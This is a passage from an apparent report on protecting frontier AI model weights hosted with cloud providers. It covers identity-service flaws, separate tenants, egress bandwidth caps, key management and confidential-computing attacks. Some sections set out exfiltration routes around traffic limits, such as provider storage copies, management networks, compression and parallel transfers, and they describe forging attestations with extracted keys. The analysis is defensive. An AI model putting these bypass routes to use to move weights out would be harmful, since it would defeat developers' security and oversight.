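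Microsoft has partly adopted the Board's recommendation on disclosing flaws. Between January and November 2025 it issued 1,096 CVEs, 53 of them for cloud flaws that required no action by customers. Its commitment covers only high-severity flaws, whereas the Board's recommendation covers all flaws. The Entra Connect Health flaw apparently had no CVE when Microsoft first warned the affected customers.

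### How much weight the figures can bear

None of Microsoft's summaries mentions an outside audit of its figures. Outside researchers found 180 flaws in its cloud and AI products at a hacking event that Microsoft organised in early 2025, but finding flaws does not show whether 95% of the signing machines have moved.

Robert Joyce, a member of the Board who was then the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to remove old technology and improve basic security. His opinion deserves some weight because he had seen evidence that few outsiders have and had just signed a report that was harsh on the company. But his post is dated 6 April 2024, before most of the reported work, and he described effort more than results.

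Several of Microsoft's headline numbers also measure effort. Microsoft put the work at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers in April 2025, and *Securing our future* (2025) put it at 35,000. The number of unused tenants removed is closer to a measure of results, because each was a possible way in, but Midnight Blizzard needed only one. The summaries do not say how many old tenants remain with weak sign-in rules or with applications that can reach Microsoft's corporate systems, which would be a better measure.

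Customers can't put much pressure on Microsoft by leaving. SecurityWeek described the company as too big to fail and its products as nearly impossible to avoid. OpenAI greatly increased its Azure commitment about a year and a half after the Board's report. It may have been satisfied with the reforms, or it may have cared more about computing power than security, but the contract is not evidence for either.

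#### What the flaws of 2026 show

In 2026, Microsoft disclosed several flaws in Entra ID of the highest or nearly the highest severity, so the programme had not removed serious errors from the identity service by its third year. The published measures cover keys, sign-ins and tenants but do not estimate how many missing checks remain in the software. A figure such as "94% of tokens" can also hide the cases that matter most. The flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema reported in 2025, for example, was in a single old interface, yet it could have exposed almost every customer.

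A longer list of flaws could be a sign of progress, because Microsoft now looks harder for flaws and publishes more of those it finds, as the Board asked. Some of the flaws may have been in the code for years, and they do not show that the programme has failed or that Microsoft's identity service is getting worse. Microsoft's own researchers found more than 48% of the flaws for which it issued CVEs in roughly the first ten months of 2025. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) also describes a system of AI agents that examines a service's code, identity settings and network together, and reports that the company's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the agents' findings.

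The Connect Health breach is stronger evidence against the programme, because attackers did use that flaw. Microsoft introduced the flaw in the month of its fourth progress report and took more than three months to find it. By July Microsoft had more than 350 automated detections for suspicious behaviour, but if the misuse began soon after the flaw appeared, none caught it quickly. The attackers got only basic information about tenants, so the breach does not test whether the new protections for signing keys work.

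Microsoft has become quicker to correct at least one kind of error. In August 2026 it took about a day to withdraw a mistaken statement that attackers had exploited an Entra ID flaw, whereas it had taken six months to correct its mistaken account of the stolen key. The August correction was much easier, since it required changing one entry and made the company look better.

### The Board after January 2025

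In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies. It is unclear whether the department has since appointed new members or given the work to another body.

The Board could not force Microsoft to act. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* describes it as an advisory body with a direct path to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President, and it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Its influence came from asking detailed questions and publishing what it learned. Microsoft corrected its explanation of the stolen key only after the Board had asked about it repeatedly, and customers had no comparable way to press for an answer. After the dismissals, the people who had questioned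 Microsoft in 2023 and 2024 could no longer check its progress as a Board.

The Board asked CISA to check every year which of the recommended practices the major providers were using, and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. An AI developer choosing between Azure, AWS and Google Cloud could use those results to compare how they protect signing keys. Microsoft's progress reports can't be used this way because they cover only Microsoft.

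## Separate tenants, outbound traffic limits and independent credentials

An AI developer can't repair its cloud provider's identity service or inspect its signing keys, but it can limit what an intruder gains by compromising them. Security teams usually adopt separate tenants, second approvals and short-lived credentials to protect against someone who has stolen an employee's account. These measures protect less well against an intruder who can forge tokens, and some don't help at all against one who controls the provider's management layer.

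*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company's weights are at most as secure as its computing provider. That is roughly right for weights in the memory of an ordinary rented machine. It is too pessimistic about the theft as a whole, because the thief also has to move a very large file out of the data center, and the developer may be able to obstruct this with controls the provider doesn't operate.

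### A research tenant with its own administrators

A developer can keep weights, training machines and their secrets in one tenant, and mail, documents and chat in another. For the separation to give much protection, nobody should administer both tenants, no application in one should have permissions in the other, and office accounts should not be guests in the research tenant. Researchers need a second account and ideally a second laptop, since malware on a shared laptop could use both sign-ins.

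Separate tenants work well against ordinary theft. Someone who phishes an office account gets that person's mail and documents but has no role that gives access to the model weights. The separation fails when people forget a connection between tenants. Midnight Blizzard moved from a neglected test tenant into Microsoft's corporate mail through one old application. Microsoft now aims to remove every route by which an identity can move between its tenants, environments and clouds, including tenants that it acquired or that employees created.

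A second tenant at the same provider adds little protection against forged tokens, because a single signing key may be valid for both tenants. The flaw Dirk-jan Mollema found would also have worked against either tenant.

Using two providers protects better than using separate tenants at one. If a developer keeps its mail at Microsoft and its weights at Amazon, a stolen Microsoft key can't sign requests to Amazon. A shared login would undo this, so the research systems need a separate sign-in. Even then, the arrangement protects the weights only against a breach at the office provider, not against one at the company that stores them.

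### An approval system outside the provider's sign-in

OpenAI's 2024 approval system may have relied on Entra ID to identify the people who approved access to weights. An independent system has to prevent an intruder from impersonating the approvers or reading the weights without their approval.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a process in which an employee who needs access to model weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose weights. To resist forged tokens, the approval system would also have to check the physical keys itself instead of accepting a token from the general sign-in service. Anthropic lists single sign-on among its access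 controls but does not say whether approvals depend on it.

The second problem is harder, because an intruder in the control plane may be able to grant access directly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) suggests "split-knowledge" cryptography, in which each of two people holds part of a secret and neither part works alone. If the secret is the key that decrypts the weights, the provider's administrators cannot add a role that would replace it. The protection ends when a machine decrypts the weights to use them.

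### Emergency accounts, short-lived credentials and logs

Administrators commonly keep one or two emergency accounts outside single sign-on, with the credentials in a safe. These let them back in if the sign-in system stops working, or if its vendor is breached and they have to cut it off. But attackers could also use these accounts. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists less secure alternative ways of signing in among the routes by which attackers bypass a main security system. Any use of an emergency account should therefore raise an alarm, and signing in to one should require a physical key.

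If an intruder compromises the provider's control plane, an emergency account in that cloud is of little use, because the intruder can lock it. The developer then needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on an account, such as the ability to disconnect a network link it owns. Staff dealing with a breach at their email provider also need another way to communicate, such as phones or another company's chat service, because the intruders may be reading their email.

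Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its privileged cloud identities must sign in again every hour. This doesn't stop a forger with a signing key, who can keep making new tokens. Expiry helps more against theft of a provider's mail or support files. An hour-long credential in the mail that Midnight Blizzard stole would almost certainly have expired before the group read the message. Anthropic has also reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, so a forger has fewer useful accounts to impersonate.

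A developer should copy its logs to a system at another company, with separate administrators, as soon as the provider writes them. That way an intruder who deletes records, as the Drift attackers did at Cloudflare, can't remove every copy. If the provider's records are detailed enough to match requests to sign-ins, the developer can also search its copies for requests with no matching sign-in, which is one sign of a forged token. An intruder in the control plane might switch off the export, so a gap in the copies should raise an alarm. The copies will still lack anything the provider didn't record, such as reads of the directory through the interface that Mollema tested.

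### Anthropic's limits on outbound traffic

The measures so far are meant to stop an intruder from reading the weights. If an intruder reads them anyway, a limit on outbound traffic is intended to keep the file from leaving.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. The controls limit how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the model weights. Security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The controls rely on the large size of the weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the policy research group IAPS, points out that a person can memorise an idea or an algorithm and pass it on in conversation, but not a file of several terabytes.

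Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to steal model weights before being detected, even after otherwise compromising its systems significantly. Building the controls had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

Anthropic has said more since then, but it has not claimed to have reached that point:

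- In February 2026 it wrote that the controls made a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", which is more modest than the forecast.
- In August 2026, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and that its internal services now had to verify each other's identity before communicating.
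- Its August risk report also has an appendix on weight security. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the growing skill of AI models at hacking was the main reason for changes throughout that report, including the appendix.

The announcement, the February report and the August post give no figure for the limit. Publishing one would help an attacker plan, but without it outsiders can't judge how much the limit would slow an attacker.

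### How long a theft would take

The time needed to transfer a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits at 8 bits per byte. A fast data-centre link carrying 100 gigabits (10¹¹ bits) per second would move them in 160 seconds. At 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second, the transfer would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

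The figures in the table are illustrative. Anthropic describes its weights only as "multi-terabyte". The last column assumes that a thief first shrinks the file to a quarter of its size.

| Outbound rate | 2 TB | 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

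A thief could realistically compress model weights to shorten the transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this threat and recommends strict upload limits in response. A thief could also save time by copying from several sites at once. If ten sites hold the same weights and each allows uploads of 10 megabits per second, an intruder at all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in under two days.

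A delay helps only if someone notices the breach before the transfer finishes. Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard each had access to mailboxes for about six weeks, long enough to finish the 18.5-day transfer twice. A cap on the total amount of data leaving is therefore safer than a cap on speed alone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

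A limit on outbound traffic can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Suppose a model sends customers 4 TB of text a day and the limit is set at that amount. A thief who used the whole limit could copy out a 2 TB file in half a day, but customers would get no answers and staff would notice at once. Using only 1% of the limit, the thief would need 50 days, but the theft might pass for ordinary traffic.

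Developers can reduce the amount of stolen data that could be hidden in a model's answers. Text usually compresses much better than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers and lowering the outbound traffic limit to match. The most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the boundary, which would write the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every message leaving a server must match an incoming request, so that a thief can't start a transfer from inside. Anthropic has built a prototype to protect the integrity of outputs by checking whether they come from a particular set of weights. Such a check could also expose stolen data disguised as answers.

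### Where the limit stops working

The calculation assumes that all data leaving the site crosses the boundary where the developer measures it. That is easiest to ensure in a building the developer controls, whereas in a rented cloud the provider runs most of the network.

Storage is the clearest gap in the outbound limit. A cloud storage service can usually copy a file directly from one account to another. The data moves between the provider's own machines, at the provider's speeds, and need not enter the network where the developer's cap applies. An intruder who could order such a copy might put 2 TB of weights in their own account within minutes, instead of the 18.5 days the transfer would take under the cap, then download them later from anywhere.

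Anthropic prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources that come from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. It says this second control is meant to make stolen tokens useless from an attacker's own machines. Both controls should work well against a stolen employee account. They should also hinder an attacker who forges credentials, unless the attacker can impersonate someone allowed to change the rules. But Anthropic says it enforces the storage restriction with "cloud-native" policy, which means the provider's own tools, so an intruder who controls those tools could turn the restriction off.

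Other routes also bypass the cap. IAPS names covert channels and the management networks that technicians use to run machines remotely. An intruder on the physical host could read weights from memory and send them out through the provider's management network. If a provider hosts the model in its own product, there may be another copy of the weights outside the developer's cap. Anthropic's 2025 report requires such partners to have equivalent security. Its examples include access approval and audit logs but not bandwidth limits.

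A limit on outbound traffic is therefore strong evidence of safety only if the developer knows where every copy is and controls every exit. In the documents from 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic does not say who operates the machines that enforce its limits. The limits probably add a lot of protection against an intruder in Anthropic's own network, but their value against an intruder in a provider's control plane depends on details that Anthropic has not published.

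### What these measures cost

Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in April 2026. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused development of most new features. Some researchers also left their usual work to help. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer. Even a rich company had to slow other work for this effort, but it covered much more than tenants and traffic limits, so these figures are an upper bound on the staff time those measures took.

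Outbound traffic limits also cause researchers small delays every day. A cluster that blocks outbound traffic by default can't fetch a new software library until someone approves the source, and researchers have to request permission to move a checkpoint to another site. Staff under pressure ask for exceptions, and each exception is a possible route for stolen data to leave. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks.

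Two tenants also need two sets of accounts, rules and updates, and a small team that administers both carelessly may be less secure than one that runs a single tenant well. Independent credentials can lock the developer out. If the separate approval system fails, nobody can reach the weights to restart a training run, and the provider can't help because the system is designed to exclude it. If staff lose every copy of a decryption key, they can't recover the weights it protects.

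### Owned and offline facilities

A developer that owns its machines does not depend on a cloud provider's control plane for them. Anthropic is moving partly in this direction. In October 2026 it added security goals for its computing platform and for the physical protection of data centres, because it was building its own data centres and using more "bare-metal" machines, which run without a provider's virtualisation layer. A developer that owns its machines also has to guard the building, vet the technicians and secure the management network itself, which large providers have done for years.

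The most demanding proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. SL5 is the top level of RAND's security scale. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for the Task Force assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the Task Force says that a contribution doesn't imply endorsement. The draft includes these requirements:

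- The network that holds protected models has no connection to any outside network, an arrangement known as an air gap. It may link several sites, through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers.
- The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy a single building and run only software that staff have tested and signed. Programmers can't write and try out code interactively inside them.
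- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so the limit holds even if other defences fail. Anything larger travels on encrypted physical media.
- Two people must be present in the secure areas at all times, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

No provider can change the hardware cap from a management console, which addresses the main weakness of an outbound traffic limit in a rented cloud. The draft leaves the cap's value as an open question and assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

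An air gap could severely hamper research. Developers that train one model across several sites constantly exchange large amounts of data between them. Under the draft, that data might have to travel by courier, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may prove infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest training that synchronises once a day using physical media. An offline network also can't serve customers, so the design suits a developer that uses its best models mainly for its own research. An air gap doesn't give complete protection either, since Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the methods a developer has to defend against.

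Buildings and chips take years to prepare, so the Task Force wants developers to start now to have the option by 2028 or 2029. Official work is at an earlier stage. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), with basic recommendations. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held that month included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for level 3.

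In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It now plans to run models for inference, meaning answering requests rather than training, in isolated environments "in the near future". Its update doesn't say how much productivity it lost, the figure other developers would most need when deciding whether to follow. IAPS's *After Mythos* calls for the US government and industry to test the feasibility and cost of secure inference in a small pilot.

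## Keys and hardware that keep the provider out

Limiting outbound traffic slows the theft of a model's weights. Encryption can make the stolen file useless, unless the thief can also get it decrypted. Whether that is possible depends on who controls the key and what they check before using it.

### Where the key sits

Encrypted storage commonly uses two keys. Software encrypts the weights with a "data key", encrypts the data key with a second key, and stores the encrypted data key beside the weights. To read the weights, software sends the encrypted data key to a key management service, which holds the second key and uses it to decrypt the data key. When a researcher at an AI developer asks for a file of weights, the next steps depend on who runs the key management service.

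With a provider-managed key, the storage service checks the researcher's token and role, gets the data key from the provider's own key service, decrypts the model weights and sends them. Anyone the storage service accepts as an authorised reader gets the weights, and an intruder who controls the provider's storage and key services could get them too. This encryption mainly protects against disk theft.

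**A customer-managed key in the provider's hardware.** The developer creates the key in the provider's key service, often inside a hardware security module, and writes a policy listing who may use it. The storage service can then decrypt the file only if the policy allows it. The developer can also log each use and disable the key. But the provider still runs the service that enforces the policy. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, the provider essentially has access to such a service and could bypass its policies. The hardware module stops a thief from copying the key, but a thief who can send the module a request it accepts can still use the key to decrypt the file.

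Anyone who can edit an encryption key's policy can also decrypt the files that key protects. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key and adds themselves to its policy. Storm-2949 did much the same to an Azure key vault in 2026.

A developer can keep its encryption key outside the provider by running its own key service, on its own premises or at another company. The provider's storage service can send each request for a data key to that outside service, but the provider then holds the data key while it decrypts the file. Alternatively, the developer's software can encrypt the weights before uploading them and decrypt them after download, so the provider's storage service never receives a usable key. Microsoft's 2025 description of "self-encryption" at OpenAI may refer to this method.

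An intruder can't bypass an outside key service by editing a policy at the provider. However, the developer has to build a service that protects its keys and must also secure the connection to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this engineering as potentially challenging.

A forged token for an authorised researcher can defeat all of these arrangements. The provider's services accept requests made with the token, and so does an outside key service if it identifies people through the provider's sign-in. To stop this, the outside service has to check something the forger lacks, such as a physical security key, a second person's approval, or proof that the request comes from an approved machine. For the most dangerous models, the paper also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a system needs to load the weights.

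| Key arrangement | Who can cause decryption | Intruder with a forged token for an authorised user | Intruder in the provider's control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed | Authorised readers; the provider | Gets the weights | Gets the weights |
| Customer-managed, in the provider's hardware | Anyone the policy allows; anyone who can edit it; the provider | Gets the weights | Probably gets the weights |
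| Held outside; the provider's storage service decrypts | Anyone the outside service accepts; the provider while it holds the data key | Gets the weights unless the outside service checks more | May get the weights by posing as an authorised user, until the developer cuts off the key |
| Held outside; the developer's software decrypts | Anyone the outside service accepts; whoever controls the machine that decrypts | Gets an encrypted file, and the weights only if the outside service also accepts the token | Gets an encrypted file, but may be able to read the weights on a rented machine |

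An encrypted file can still be worth stealing, because the thief can keep it and try to get the key later. Storing the key outside the provider's cloud doesn't protect the weights once a rented machine has decrypted them to run the model.

### Protecting weights while a model runs

Confidential computing addresses this last problem. In May 2024, OpenAI proposed that accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, should prove cryptographically that they are genuine. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip, and a developer could encrypt them so that only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. OpenAI also wanted to keep weights away from unauthorised cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and from anyone misusing their credentials. It warned that the technology was new, that the versions for ordinary processors had had flaws, and that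 success was "far from given".

Nvidia now sells accelerators with much of this protection. They work alongside a processor with a matching feature, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the hardware, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a key service releases the key. Together, the process works roughly like this:

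1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the provider's host software never holds.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The accelerator starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its traffic with the processor.
4. The processor and the accelerator each produce an attestation, a signed statement about their own state. The processor's statement includes the software fingerprint, and the signatures can be traced to the manufacturers.
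5. The virtual machine sends its attestation to the developer's key service, along with a temporary public key.
6. The key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back, so that only this machine can use it.
7. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, re-encrypts them for the accelerator and sends them over. The accelerator decrypts them and runs the model.

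In this design the key service releases the key to approved software on genuine hardware, not to a person, so a forged token is not enough to get it. An intruder would have to make that software leak the weights or get other software approved, which makes the system that builds the software an attractive target. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list, or an attacker could run one with a known flaw and use it to get the key.

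The developer should also not rely on the provider to check the attestation, because an intruder at the provider might then be able to approve a fake machine.

#### Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a way to protect model weights on accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. Only a small program called a loader, which runs in its own virtual machine, can access the decrypted weights. It sends the accelerator only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A key server gives the loader its keys only after checking an attestation. Most of the surrounding software can then change often without putting the weights at risk.

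Anthropic said it would still rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines, because sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator was not yet well established. The design would therefore hinder an intruder in Anthropic's own systems much more than one who controlled the provider's host software. Anthropic said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict which features would result.

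Cohere, a smaller AI developer, sells a confidential service for running models. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the cloud provider and Cohere itself among the parties that a customer does not have to trust, but acknowledges that some of the hardware vendor's low-level software is not open source.

### What the large clouds offer

In September 2025, only Azure and Google Cloud offered Nvidia's H100 accelerators with confidential computing in production, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). No cloud provider yet offered the feature on Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B100. The H100 did not encrypt its own memory. It also did not encrypt the fast links between accelerators, so programs that split a large model across several chips had to send protected data through the CPU, which was slower.

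**Google Cloud** has since moved to Blackwell. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 chip, which has no fast direct link to other accelerators and so is poorly suited to the largest models. Google has also made the H100 generally available in Confidential Space, a service designed to exclude both Google and the person running the workload. Customers can have Intel check attestations independently before releasing their keys. Apple runs part of its Private Cloud Compute service on Google Cloud with Intel's and Nvidia's protections, and the two companies developed open-source host software for it. An AI developer that is a large enough customer might be able to negotiate something similar.

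**Azure** had confidential H100 machines in 2025. That information is more than a year old, and Azure may now protect newer accelerators in the same way.

**AWS** takes a different approach with Nitro, its own system of hardware and software for running virtual machines. AWS designed Nitro to give its staff no access to customers' machines, and guarantees this in its service terms. Customers can also create Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that can prove to a key service which software they are running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a third party has verified the restrictions on staff access, and cite a 2023 report by the security consultancy NCC Group. That report is better evidence than AWS's word alone, but it can't cover later changes.

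Nitro's protection depends heavily on AWS, which designs the system and controls its software. An intruder who changed that software or stole the key that signs attestations might be able to defeat the protection. Even if access to the machines is restricted, an intruder might still use the control plane to copy a machine or change a security policy.

The evidence is thinnest for the cloud companies' own accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Lugani and Narjala name only Nvidia accelerators in their announcement. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, and urged chip designers to add it. It didn't name the chips, but it uses both TPUs and Trainium, so it probably meant at least one of them. A developer that uses these chips should ask whether the accelerator itself can produce an attestation, since a protected processor doesn't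 protect weights sent to an unprotected accelerator.

If an accelerator lacks its own protection, a provider can attach it to a protected virtual machine and block other programs from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this setup is "not airtight", partly because the model's weights travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted.

#### Azure Integrated HSM

Microsoft's Azure Integrated HSM protects cryptographic keys in hardware for cloud and AI workloads. In its July 2026 progress report, Microsoft says that publishing firmware, drivers and other software for the module has made it more transparent. Outsiders can look for flaws in the published code, but a customer also needs proof that the server it rents runs that code.

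As with any hardware module, a developer would still need a rule for who can use the keys inside it, enforced by something other than the provider's sign-in. The module also doesn't encrypt the weights in memory while the model runs, so it complements confidential computing but doesn't replace it.

#### Several accelerators at once

Large models need many accelerators, so the links between the chips need protection too. Asad and Grunseid say that Nvidia's Blackwell encrypts them. But Yin and Wang (2026) tested Nvidia's B300 and found, in *The Serialized Bridge*, that the customer's attestation doesn't cover the software that configures the switches between accelerators, or that software's settings. The provider runs this software, so an intruder there could change it or its settings without the attestation showing it. That wouldn't necessarily expose the weights, since the traffic is encrypted.

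These sources also disagree about the accelerator's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell encrypts it, whereas Yin and Wang say the chip blocks unauthorised access without encrypting it. Either design should stop intruders who control only the provider's software, but the difference would matter more if someone could read the memory chips directly.

### Attacks on protected memory

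In 2025, researchers broke the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment. Each attack in the table used an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a server and one of its memory modules, so the attacker needed physical access to the server. DDR5 is a newer generation of memory than DDR4.

| Attack | Equipment and cost | What it affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
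| Battering RAM | Interposer for DDR4; under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read protected data and could also change it on Intel's system |
| WireTap | Interposer for DDR4; up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX | Read protected data, including keys that sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Interposer for DDR5 and second-hand equipment; under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine; passed Nvidia's attestation without any protection |

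Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail. The cost given for WireTap is the top of a range that Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives for WireTap and Battering RAM together.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious results. It showed that hobbyists could build the attack equipment for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the server's operating system, which an intruder at a cloud provider might already have.

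#### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD say their products don't promise to stop this kind of physical attack. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it would not issue CVEs. It kept that position in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope.

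Intel says an optional setting on its newer server processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD has issued firmware updates as an additional safeguard against a different physical attack, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that fully fixing Battering RAM and TEE.fail requires new processor hardware. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on current processors with an update.

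The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that runs and guards its own servers. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, and a remote intruder such as Storm-0558 could not have fitted a circuit board. But a developer that rents machines wants confidential computing partly to avoid having to trust the provider, which owns the building, hires the technicians and decides who may open a server. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware. The technology is therefore likely to restrict a provider's compromised software more reliably than its compromised staff.

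This also makes it hard to meet the top two levels of RAND's security scale, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say require protected environments to resist physical attacks. If a processor's maker doesn't claim to protect against such attacks, the developer has to prevent them with locks, guards and inspections, which in a rented building means relying on the provider again.

#### A stolen attestation key can work elsewhere

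An attacker may not need to break into the provider's building. Chuang and colleagues used a key from one machine to sign false statements about software running without any protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and pose as a protected machine to a developer's key service. If the service released the weights' key to any genuine Intel processor running approved software, the attacker could decrypt a stolen copy of the weights.

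The developer can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of those it knows are in a guarded building. Intel says platform owners can help by identifying which machines' certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that some companies that use protected hardware for cryptocurrency services are adopting such lists. An AI developer would be safer keeping the list in its own key service, because an intruder at the provider might add a machine to a list that the provider maintains.

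#### Attacks that need no physical access

Three attacks on AMD processors, described in 2026, need only software. They are more relevant to a remote breach of a cloud provider because an intruder who controls a server's host software could use them.

- In Fabricked, an attacker who controls the host can read and change a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation, according to Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* says that it worked every time.
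- Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, broke the integrity of AMD's protected machines, meaning that an attacker could interfere with what they run. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a matching flaw, for which the company has released mitigations.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the extraction of a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Since attestation keys depend on this secret, a developer should be wary of accepting attestations from that generation.

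Confidential computing still helps despite these attacks, because an intruder who could read an unprotected machine's memory directly would need an exploitable flaw in the particular processor to read a protected machine's memory. Because of these attacks, a key service should check the processor's model and security updates as well as the software, and refuse machines with known weaknesses.

### What the protection costs

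Confidential computing barely slows the accelerator's calculations. Yin and Wang measured them at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. The delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the accelerator, and between accelerators.

How much the protection slows a model therefore depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid compared the same eight-accelerator B200 machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their throughput when answering requests, but standard software could lose 30–40%. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% on the B300, and in one test they recovered more than half of the loss by changing a single setting. They also used a better loading program to cut the time to load a model with about 120 billion parameters from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds.

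The two results are compatible, because Asad and Grunseid's lowest figures come from systems they had already tuned. Both pairs work for companies involved in confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Phala, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. Yin and Wang caution that their main figures come from single runs.

Training loses more performance in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% with eight accelerators, all of it from encrypting the traffic between them. The same loss on a training run with $1 billion of computing would waste $100–130 million. The loss for a frontier model could be higher, because developers train across many machines. Asad and Grunseid tested only one, and they expect traffic between machines to be harder to handle in confidential mode.

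### Whether developers use it for training

Neither OpenAI's 2024 proposals nor Anthropic's 2025 publications report using confidential computing for a main training run. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic leaves training out of its design, but it notes that if training takes place on ordinary machines, unencrypted weights exist before the developer can encrypt them for protected use. It suggests either securing the training machines as well as possible and promptly destroying the unencrypted copies, or training inside a protected environment from the start.

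Developers may adopt the technology for customer requests sooner than for training. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, predicts with about 70% confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. Customers might pay for the protection because it covers their own data as well as the weights. Protecting a training run has no comparable benefit for customers, and the developer would bear the 10–13% loss alone.

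## Contracts, notification duties and developers' own security commitments

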